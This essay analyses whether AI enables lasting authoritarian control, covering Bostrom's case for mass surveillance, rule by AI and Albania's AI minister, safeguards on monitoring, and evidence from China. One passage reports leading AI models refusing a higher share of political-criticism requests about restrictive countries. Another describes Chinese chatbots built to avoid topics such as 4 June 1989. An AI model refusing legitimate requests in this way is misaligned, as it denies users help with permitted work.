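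A ruler can also control a country without understanding it well. North Korea's government has presumably never seen an honest opinion poll, and it has ruled since 1948. Farrell and colleagues accept that pervasive surveillance could work in the short term. They expect the damage to come later, as uncorrected mistakes lead to resentment and unrest. Their argument is a reason to doubt that AI tyranny would be permanent, but it offers little comfort to people living under such a regime. Misinformed rulers may even do more harm in the meantime, because they can start disastrous wars. Farrell and colleagues think Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and Russian strength.

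### Adoption may be slow enough for institutions to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep control of AI, and that its largest effects will take decades, which gives institutions time to respond. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

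Narayanan restated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in July. A new technology has to pass through four stages: researchers improve its capabilities, companies build products, early users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. For example, factory owners gained little when they first used electricity as a direct replacement for steam engines, and redesigning factories around it took about 40 years. Narayanan says that organisations and laws have not really started adapting to AI, even in software engineering. The framework might fail after an abrupt change, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves, but Narayanan doesn't expect that to remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

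Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that ChatGPT's huge number of users shows access to AI rather than real adoption, which depends on how long people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank report that, at an earlier date, 40% of US adults used AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

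Business figures from 2026 still show a gap between using AI and reorganising around it. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which only 37% said AI was contributing to operating profits. Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) calls the way people are adopting AI so ordinary that it is boring. The evidence so far fits a pattern in which individuals adopt AI quickly and organisations change more slowly.

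But only some parts of the surveillance scenario depend on slow organisational change. People would become dependent on an assistant only after banks, clinics and employers had rebuilt their services around it, which could well take decades. A single agency with the data and a budget can read a population's messages without any such change, and a new instruction can alter an assistant's answers for every user the same day.

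Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar concession about crime in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that an attacker can cause harm without the slow adoption process that organisations go through. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable abilities are dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government powers over what companies may release.

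Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They point out that emergency powers bypass the democratic process, and that attacks with dynamite, then a new technology, helped to justify the growth of FBI surveillance. A government that decided which models companies could release could also reduce the number of independent assistants, and the sceptics rely on competition between assistants as one safeguard against manipulation.

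But resilience depends on legislatures and agencies doing their ordinary work well. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government often doesn't, and say that even widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing have not yet led to concrete federal action. Slow adaptation therefore affects the institutions that oversee surveillance as well as those that conduct it. If a police force can buy a system in a month and a legislature needs five years to regulate it, the police benefit from the delay.

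Institutions sometimes act quickly to limit surveillance. The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI* reports that by 2020 the Los Angeles and Chicago police and many Canadian forces had refused to use Clearview, a facial recognition service launched three years earlier. Schneier on Security's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025) describes limits on police facial recognition in Massachusetts as a response to public concern about racial bias. But the same essay predicts that AI will arrive first where there is least public oversight, and people can object to a tool only if they know the police are using it.

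Whether AI is a "normal" technology has little bearing on the risk of surveillance. An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that the question misses the point, because AI makes it possible to watch entire populations either way. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree. Their original essay lists mass surveillance and support for authoritarianism among AI's serious risks, and says that these risks become more important if AI is normal. Although they deny that AI will inevitably escape human control, they don't deny that people will use it to control others. Narayanan even says that if AI owned and ran companies, that would already be catastrophic for democratic government, whether or not the AI behaved well. On that point, the leading sceptics are close to the writers who fear a gradual loss of control.

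### Citizens can use AI to watch the powerful

AI that lets governments read documents cheaply lets everyone else do so too. More than 370 journalists worked for about a year on the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents about offshore companies, before publication in 2016. If the documents averaged 1,000 words, GPT-6 Luna could read them all for about $1,500. Reporters would still have to check what it found and persuade people to talk, but a local newspaper could afford a search that once required an international team. The newspaper could, for example, compare ten years of council contracts with councillors' declared interests, and a defence lawyer could look for contradictions in thousands of pages of police records.

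The Bulwark describes an optimistic future in which competition between AI systems makes governments and technology companies more accountable to the public. Schneier on Security suggests that AI could act as a voting proxy and help people take part in deciding many more complex ballot questions, though such uses may spread slowly because of legitimate concerns about mistakes and bias. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* mentions optimists who think that tools such as Claude and ChatGPT could undermine autocratic rule because they are hard to censor.

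The main weakness in this hope is unequal access to information. A state can install cameras and demand phone companies' records, but a citizen with the same language model can read only what is public or leaked. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, argue that today's systems amplify authoritarian power because they process huge amounts of data, reach conclusions that outsiders can't inspect, and make decisions without human involvement. A journalist with a chatbot can't inspect those conclusions either unless someone opens the system to scrutiny. Autocracies can also block foreign AI assistants and require domestic ones to avoid forbidden subjects.

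Abuse may be hard to recognise even when people have good tools. The Bulwark quotes Steven Feldstein, an expert on democracy and technology, as saying that AI-driven "micro-repression" needs fewer people than conventional repression, involves less physical harassment and costs less. A critic might face a slow permit, an unexpected credit check and a refused travel request. Each could be routine, and officials could deny any connection. To find a pattern, a reporter would need records of how the same offices treated thousands of other people.

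Where people have a legal right to public records and the press can publish safely, cheap AI analysis could still expose abuses that would otherwise go unnoticed, reducing the harm and the chance that it lasts. AI does little to replace those rights where they are missing, and a newspaper that discovers an illegal watch list still needs a court that will order the government to delete it.

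## The case for pervasive monitoring or rule by AI

Some people would accept a watch list, or even constant monitoring of everyone, if the alternative were bad enough. Others want AI to take over decisions that officials make corruptly or badly. The two positions are independent. The first would give human governments far more power to watch people, while the second would give humans less control over government and need not involve surveillance.

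### If anyone could destroy a city

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have confiscated every battery and window, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other scientists would have discovered it too. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Bostrom thinks it was luck that real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are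 very hard to produce.

The argument for mass surveillance has four premises:

1. If technology keeps developing, someone will eventually find an easy way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction.
2. In any large population, a few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Secrecy, deterrence and control of materials could not reliably stop all of them.
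4. Only policing that intercepts almost every attempt, in every country, could then prevent devastation.

The general hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot stop every small group from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve the most serious problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

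Ordinary improvements in policing would not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,300 people today. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99%, the rest would still destroy 83 cities. The police would have to stop 99.99% to reduce the number to about one.

Mass surveillance helps mainly with this kind of danger. Bostrom also describes technologies that reward a state for striking first, harms that accumulate from many people's ordinary actions, as with climate change, and unforeseen accidents. Watching citizens would do little about most of these. It might even make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on governments skilled at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

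### The freedom tag

To illustrate such policing, Bostrom describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to software that classifies the wearer's hand movements, activities and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

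Bostrom writes that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world output if the annual cost fell to around $140 per person. The $140 is a condition of his claim, not an estimate of what the tags would cost. At that price, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost $1.08 trillion a year, which is about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates but 0.8% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

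OpenAI's cheapest transcription costs $0.003 a minute. At that rate, transcribing sixteen hours of audio a day would cost about $1,050 per person per year, before any analysis of the video. A government that ran its own software and skipped the silences would pay much less. The price is no longer absurd, but nobody has shown that $140 is achievable.

People often mistake the freedom tag for a proposal. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a student newspaper's account of a 2019 talk, quotes Bostrom as saying the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the paper, Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that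 the hypothesis is true. Bostrom does not judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against them.

The argument also supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. It gives a government no reason to monitor protests or unpopular opinions.

### Rare attackers and narrower controls

One objection is that very few people want to kill millions of others. Bostrom replies that a few may be enough, and that halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. A self-spreading virus might need one, whereas bombs that each destroy a city might need hundreds. Suppose the number required could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would cover only log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of a step, or about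 10% of the three steps in the range. For a millionfold range, which has six steps, it would cover about 5%.

This answers the objection about motives, but the first premise is still a conjecture. If mass destruction continues to require money, expertise and teamwork, most of the few people who want it will fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Bostrom would answer that an easier weapon might have let the same cult kill billions.

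Narrower controls might also be enough. Aum had killed people with the same gas in Matsumoto nine months before it attacked Tokyo, and the police were preparing to raid its premises when the Tokyo attack happened. A quicker investigation of that one group could have prevented the attack without monitoring the public. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Closer supervision of people who handle dangerous pathogens is an obvious response to such a case.

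Bostrom supports many such measures and suggests starting with them. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. But he warns that each measure protects against only some technologies, perhaps temporarily, and that none would work if a dangerous technology's ingredients were as common as glass and batteries. The warning is correct, but targeted controls address dangers that people can already identify, whereas the freedom tag is meant to protect against an invention that may not exist.

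In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that researchers map how technologies depend on one another, find the branches that lead to dangerous inventions before anyone makes them, and decide which to avoid. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who can know which parts are likely to fail without understanding every part in detail. A good map would weaken the case for watching everyone, because governments could guard particular branches of research instead. But it would also show attackers where to look, so its makers might have to keep the most useful parts secret.

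### Waiting for a warning

Bostrom argues that governments might have to build a surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby, rather than wait for a black ball to appear. A reliable system would take years to build, whereas the warning might come only days or hours before an attack, for instance if a blogger worked out how anyone could misuse a newly published laboratory result. He also points out that the superpowers failed to get rid of their nuclear weapons in decades of trying, although both accepted that the danger was real.

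A would-be dictator would want to inherit a standby system, and Bostrom admits that it could make oppression more likely. He offers three replies. Engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to approve its use and each saw only the information it needed. A careful project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a panic. And protection from mass destruction might be worth a higher risk of tyranny.

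The reply about calm times depends on the safeguards surviving the next panic. A frightened government could remove safeguards from an existing system more easily than it could build a new system.

Nobody knows the probabilities needed to judge whether the protection would be worth the added risk. By Caplan's guesses, a single world government would raise the chance of a thousand-year tyranny from 0.1% to 25%. Someone who accepts these figures should support a world government with freedom tags only if it would reduce the chance of some equally terrible catastrophe by at least about 25 percentage points. Bostrom does not require a full world government, but some authority would have to compel every state to monitor its citizens, including states with a constitutional right to privacy, because attackers could shelter in a single exempt country.

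Ćirković adds that oppression may create the attackers that surveillance is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering during China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but the damage would depend on how many attackers the surveillance stopped. If monitoring doubled the number of would-be attackers from 8,300 to 16,600 and stopped half of them, as many would remain as without monitoring. If it stopped 99.99%, fewer than two would succeed. The first systems that governments could realistically build would be much closer to the 50% case, so they would do most of the political harm while providing little protection.

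### Whether AI could govern better

The argument for rule by AI begins with ordinary bad government. Officials give contracts to their friends, ministers plan for the next election, and two clerks treat identical claims differently. Software has no friends or career, can apply one rule to every case, and can read every contract the state has ever signed. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Some public decisions are better than others, no matter who makes them.
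2. AI systems can identify the better decisions more reliably than officials and voters can.
3. Whoever can identify better decisions more reliably should have the authority to make them.
4. AI systems should therefore make these decisions, with little human control.

The second premise may be true of some tasks, such as spotting duplicate invoices, but the advantages are less secure than they look. Software that treats every case the same way also makes the same mistakes in every case. It can plan for fifty years only if the government doesn't change its instructions before each election. More data helps less where people are afraid to say what they think.

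The philosopher John Danaher examined an argument of this kind in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), adapting David Estlund's work on rule by experts. Danaher's main objection would apply even if AI made good decisions. He argues that the legitimacy of a public decision depends partly on its results, but also on whether the people who must live with it can take part in making it and understand the reasons for it.

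Suppose an AI system decides to build a new clinic in the east of a city, where it will save the most lives. People in the west ask why they have to travel further. If the only accurate explanation is a calculation that no human can follow, they can't tell whether it accounted for the closure of their bus route, and can only trust the system's record.

A defender might say that a good record is enough, since patients take medicines that work in ways nobody fully understands. But people can usually refuse a medicine, which they can't do with a law. Danaher considered two responses, resisting such systems and finding ways for people to take part alongside them, and doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

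### Who sets the goals

Even an honest system needs someone to set its goals. Suppose two companies bid to build a bridge, and software scores each bid out of 100 for price and for quality.

| | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 75 |
| Company B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 77.5 |

Company A wins if price counts for 60% of the total, and Company B wins if it counts for 50%. An official who can change this weight after seeing the bids can choose the winner without bribing anyone to alter a score. The official could also write the specification so that only one company qualifies. The right weight depends on how much the public wants to spend now to avoid repairs later.

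Someone also has to be able to correct the system. If officials can overrule it, corrupt ones can do so to help their friends, but if no official can, the system's errors will last until the system itself detects them, and it may never detect an error in its own goals. Better software doesn't remove this dilemma, so defenders of rule by AI have to say which people would make the final decisions and who would oversee them.

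### Albania's AI minister

Albania put a version of the argument into practice, at least in name. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI system with a human face and voice. Its field was public procurement, the state's purchases from private companies. Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding contracts would move step by step from ministries to the AI platform, which Rama said would remove favouritism. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama later described Albania as a country of cousins and said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals.

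A week after the announcement, Diella appeared on screens in parliament. Its speech to lawmakers, as quoted by DW, included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function", which is the argument from good results. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune, 2025).

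A human remained legally responsible for the virtual ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree that makes Rama answerable for setting it up and running it, and concludes that Diella was not really part of the government.

In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for senior officials at the agency that built Diella. According to Tirana Times, they included the director and deputy director, whom prosecutors suspect of belonging to a group that rigged the agency's tenders. By August 2026 prosecutors were alleging kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes, and authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Nobody had yet been indicted, and the tenders under investigation did not include Diella's own development.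 Later that month, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of being central to the scheme, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

No public evidence shows that Diella has awarded a contract. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it in February as still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government announcement apparently from autumn 2026, sets a target of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn.

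In November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer had to collect paperwork for every bid. Rama also announced a second AI system for procurement, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, losing bidders and anyone else with concerns would be able to check the process manually.

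Fourteen months after the appointment, there are no results that could show whether AI awards contracts more honestly than people do. But the case illustrates the problem of who controls the system. If the allegations are true, taking the choice of winner away from ministries would have given power to an agency with corrupt managers. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, an account of a New York Times article, reports concerns that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence. It also quotes a more hopeful scholar, Dr Hoxhaj, who notes that the government has not interfered with the investigation.

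The checks that worked came from outside the software. Prosecutors investigated the agency. The actor Anila Bisha, who had licensed her face and voice for a chatbot but not for a minister, took the government to court. According to Ta Nea, the court refused to suspend Diella but let Bisha's case proceed. An AI minister could also make officials less accountable, because they could blame it for unpopular decisions. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats an observer's joke to that effect.

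Defenders can reply that Albania's human-run procurement is not very open. According to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025), prosecutors announced an indictment of the deputy prime minister in October 2025, alleging that she had manipulated the procurement for a €190 million tunnel project. Voters in older democracies also struggle to find out why a company won a contract, and lobbyists often have more influence than the public. On this view, it is fairer to compare the software with existing governments than with an ideal parliament.

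This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect transparency from AI but not from ministers. It supports using software to limit officials' discretion, for example by flagging every contract that attracted only one bidder. But it doesn't justify removing human control, because a minister who rigs a tender can at least lose an election or go to prison. If the problem is that powerful people escape these penalties, a system they commission and control is unlikely to solve it.

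### Monitoring with limits

Governments could adopt parts of both ideas without watching everyone or handing over authority. The main designs address different objections.

| Design | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted analysis | Officials reading innocent people's data | Officials asking for the wrong thing |
| Approval by several bodies | One person misusing the system | All the bodies answering to one party |
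| Citizen panels | Police and software deciding alone | Prejudices that many citizens share |
| Public audit | Unexplained decisions and hidden changes to goals | A government that ignores the auditors |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers becoming permanent by default | Routine renewal |

Encrypted analysis lets investigators get the answer to a question without seeing all the data behind it. In 2010, FBI agents hunting two bank robbers in Arizona and Colorado collected about 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near several robberies to find a phone that had been at more than one. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), by Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum, describes a way to compare such lists in encrypted form and reveal only the numbers they have in common.

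The method works because the question of whether a phone was near three banks has a definite answer. There is no definite answer to whether its owner is planning an attack, and encryption does not reduce false alarms. The same technique would also find everyone who attended three particular protests. Encryption protects bystanders but not the people a government chooses to look for, so it matters who approves the search.

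Bostrom suggests that citizens could help decide which recordings the authorities see. When software flagged something suspicious, it would send an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen people, and the authorities would see the original only if at least ten of those people thought it needed investigation. This would protect people from a few suspicious neighbours, but not from widespread prejudice. If 5% of the population would report a harmless recording, it would reach the authorities about 3% of the time. But if 20% would report it, perhaps because they distrust a religious minority whose prayers it shows, it would reach them 99.8% of the time.

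Public audit is the best answer to the problem of goals. In the bridge example, the government could publish how much price would count before any bids arrived, and auditors could rerun the scores with the companies' names removed. A losing bidder could then examine and challenge the reasons for the decision, which would meet much of Danaher's objection even if nobody understood every step inside the software. Rama's promised manual checks would help do this, provided that bidders could see the rules as well as the result. To reduce domination as well, courts would need the power to act on the auditors' findings.

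Expiry dates make a government justify its powers again. They conflict with Bostrom's reply about timing, because a system that lawmakers have switched off can't respond to a threat that appears suddenly. They also achieve little unless the law requires officials to delete the data and remove the equipment, because a later government could otherwise restart the system in a day.

These limits are easiest to apply where the danger is specific. SecureDNA, a free screening service, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of hazardous sequences, using encryption so that it never has access to a customer's order in readable form. It searches only these orders, not people's conversations or the rest of their lives, and auditors can test it by submitting dangerous sequences. It deals with a danger that biologists already recognise, but it would not stop someone who could build a weapon from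 only glass, metal and a battery.

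## Does AI surveillance suppress opposition?

Suppressing opposition can mean reducing protests, silencing critics or changing their minds. The difference affects how long a government's control could last, because people who stop protesting can still organise, and people who stop criticising the government may still act on their beliefs when it becomes safe. The evidence on protests is fairly good and comes mostly from China. The best evidence on speech comes from democracies, and there is very little evidence on beliefs.

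### Facial recognition and the weather

Police buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could find more protests in places with more facial recognition even if the technology reduced protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem and produced the first systematic evidence that AI helps an autocracy keep control.

They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events reported in news worldwide. They then searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, and found about 28,000 made by police and other security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the whole province.

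Beraja and colleagues found that police bought more AI surveillance technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

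To find out whether the purchases worked, the researchers needed something that makes unrest more likely but doesn't depend on how much AI the police own. They used the weather, which affects how willing people are to march and can also cause hardship that leads them to protest. They started with 18 measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, so they also included whether people elsewhere in China were protesting that day. In effect, they compared places that had different weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country.

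Weather that normally led to unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more facial recognition technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had more of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

These figures are imprecise. In the version with the most controls, the standard error is consistent with a cut of between about 2% and 54%, assuming the weather's own effect is known exactly.

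Local governments that buy a lot of AI might have fewer protests only because they are richer or better run. To check this, Beraja and colleagues ran a placebo test on AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found no detectable effect on unrest. Places with more past unrest also did not respond differently to the weather. These tests rule out the most obvious alternative explanations, but police AI was still not distributed at random, and a news database can't include unreported protests.

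Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This partly supports the fear that AI could replace human enforcers. Companies with police contracts in areas with unrest also produced about 49% more software within two years, so repression helped to pay for better AI. But Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability, and describe it as one part of the state's coercive power.

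### Cameras, software and red armbands

Later work helps explain why cameras did so little on their own. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. The most heavily monitored spots had fewer protests within 200 metres, but some protests appeared to have moved a few streets away. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests overall, especially if they also had many cameras, but cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests.

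The paper's explanation is that visible cameras make people protest elsewhere, whereas facial recognition lets police find the organisers before a crowd gathers. The city-level result is only a correlation, but if police in restless cities buy more facial recognition, the correlation would understate the technology's effect.

People still have to act on what the software finds. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) describes neighbourhood workers who patrol in red armbands, visit people the authorities consider risky and try to settle complaints. Many neighbourhoods score these workers out of ten each month. Workers lose one point for a missed visit and two to five for letting a complaint grow into collective action. Guo found that having more workers made complaints less likely to turn into unrest, but having more cameras did not.

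Local governments now also monitor their patrol workers. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang on 51,611 procurement contracts. Workers must carry phones that track them and must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Cities that monitored workers like this had significantly fewer protests. AI may therefore suppress protest partly by making poorly motivated workers do their jobs, rather than replacing them.

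A fall in protests can also have a harmless cause. If a neighbourhood worker gets a landlord to mend a leaking roof, the tenants have no reason to march. If the worker threatens the tenants instead, they have more reason to march but are afraid to. Both cases look the same in a count of protests. The workers in Guo's study do both, reassuring some people and sternly warning others.

The effect on behaviour may not last either. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese surveillance projects that happened to start around the time of national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant in everyday matters, but the effect faded as they got used to being watched and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. More surveillance could not sustain the early gains.

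Krakowski (2022) argues that surveillance can even provoke opposition. In research on communist Poland, Krakowski and Anselm Hager found that communities with more secret police officers organised more protests but committed less sabotage. Being watched made people angry and gave them a reason to show which side they were on. Polish villagers could often guess who was spying on them, but software that reads messages is harder to notice, so it may cause less anger.

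### Xinjiang

China has taken AI surveillance furthest in Xinjiang, the north-western region where it has detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data on residents and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch analysed the IJOP app in 2019 and found that it treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or used someone else's phone.

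According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what they called education and training, and formally detained another 706. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says that early versions of the platform misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as high risk. Police had orders to follow the platform without question.

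Even crude software can help a government imprison people on an enormous scale. Xinjiang is weaker evidence that AI by itself prevents opposition, because the state also built camps and checkpoints and advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in about a year. Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring fell elsewhere, but their results may not apply to Xinjiang, because their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the region's police AI contracts.

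### The protests of November 2022

The most widespread political protests in China since 1989 began in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi. On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that COVID-19 barriers had trapped the victims. Residents marched the next day, and crowds soon gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, takes this as a sign that the government can be slow to react to new forms of dissent.

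According to Ryan and colleagues, the police later traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had never dealt with an officer, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. The protests soon ended. But on 7 December the government dropped most of its COVID restrictions, as the protesters had demanded. The policy was already under strain from its cost and the spread of infections, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed to the change.

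Surveillance did not prevent these protests, but it probably helped to end them. That is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, since preventing a quarter of the extra unrest on a tense day still leaves most of it. Facial recognition is also most useful against a small group of organisers, and much less useful on the first night of a protest over a grievance that almost everyone shares, when thousands turn up without much organisation.

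### The social credit system

China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, local experiments and regulations, many of which apply to companies. There is no national score based on everything a citizen does, though foreign accounts often describe one. The courts run the best-known blacklist, which stops people who ignore court judgments, usually over debts, from buying plane and high-speed train tickets.

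Some Chinese cities tried scoring residents. Rongcheng gave each person 1,000 points, added more for good deeds such as volunteering, and deducted points for offences. The central government later told local authorities to penalise people only where the law allowed it. The social credit system can make life miserable for someone on a blacklist, but there is little sign that it keeps the whole population from opposing the government.

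In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used COVID health codes to stop a protest. They turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, some of whom were travelling there to demand their frozen savings. A red code barred its holder from transport and most public places. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials. Health codes gave officials more power to stop a protest than local credit scores, which most people could ignore, because nobody could move around without a code.

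*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND report by Mei and Jake Rinaldi (2026), describes AI as a workaround for the fragmentation of Chinese policing. Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy that carries out the work remains divided. AI platforms are supposed to give the central leadership a clearer view without a reorganisation, but the report warns that they may create new vulnerabilities.

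### Language models as censors and analysts

According to Ryan and colleagues, AI now does much of China's online censorship, deleting banned material within seconds. The censorship also covers private messages. Law recounts that in September 2025, after a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150, a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague.

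Companies still need people to catch satire and coded language. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, who most often earned 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. Reviewers also report the AI's mistakes so that engineers can correct them, which may eventually make many reviewers unnecessary.

Chinese chatbots have political rules built in before release. A Chinese standard requires developers to test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal or undesirable". Human Rights in China's July *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes the results in Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. The model suggested changing the subject when asked about Xi or the events of 4 June 1989, but gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump.

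Such restrictions may also affect models from other countries. According to HRIC, Meta's Oversight Board tested ten leading models, some of them from outside China, and found that they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. A user who is refused can still hold the opinion, but will find it a little harder to put into words or support with facts.

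Police forces have also adopted language models, although it is unclear how well they work. Many local forces announced in 2025 that they were using the Chinese model DeepSeek. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu, said its system analysed suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, so these announcements are better evidence of what the police want than of what they can do.

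The evidence is firmer that analysts use language models to compile files on people. According to HRIC's September *Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic found that operators it suspected of working for the Chinese government had used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 to produce dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and followers of the Falun Gong religious movement, many of them outside mainland China. Other users linked to Chinese security bodies targeted people who organise commemorations of the Tiananmen killings.

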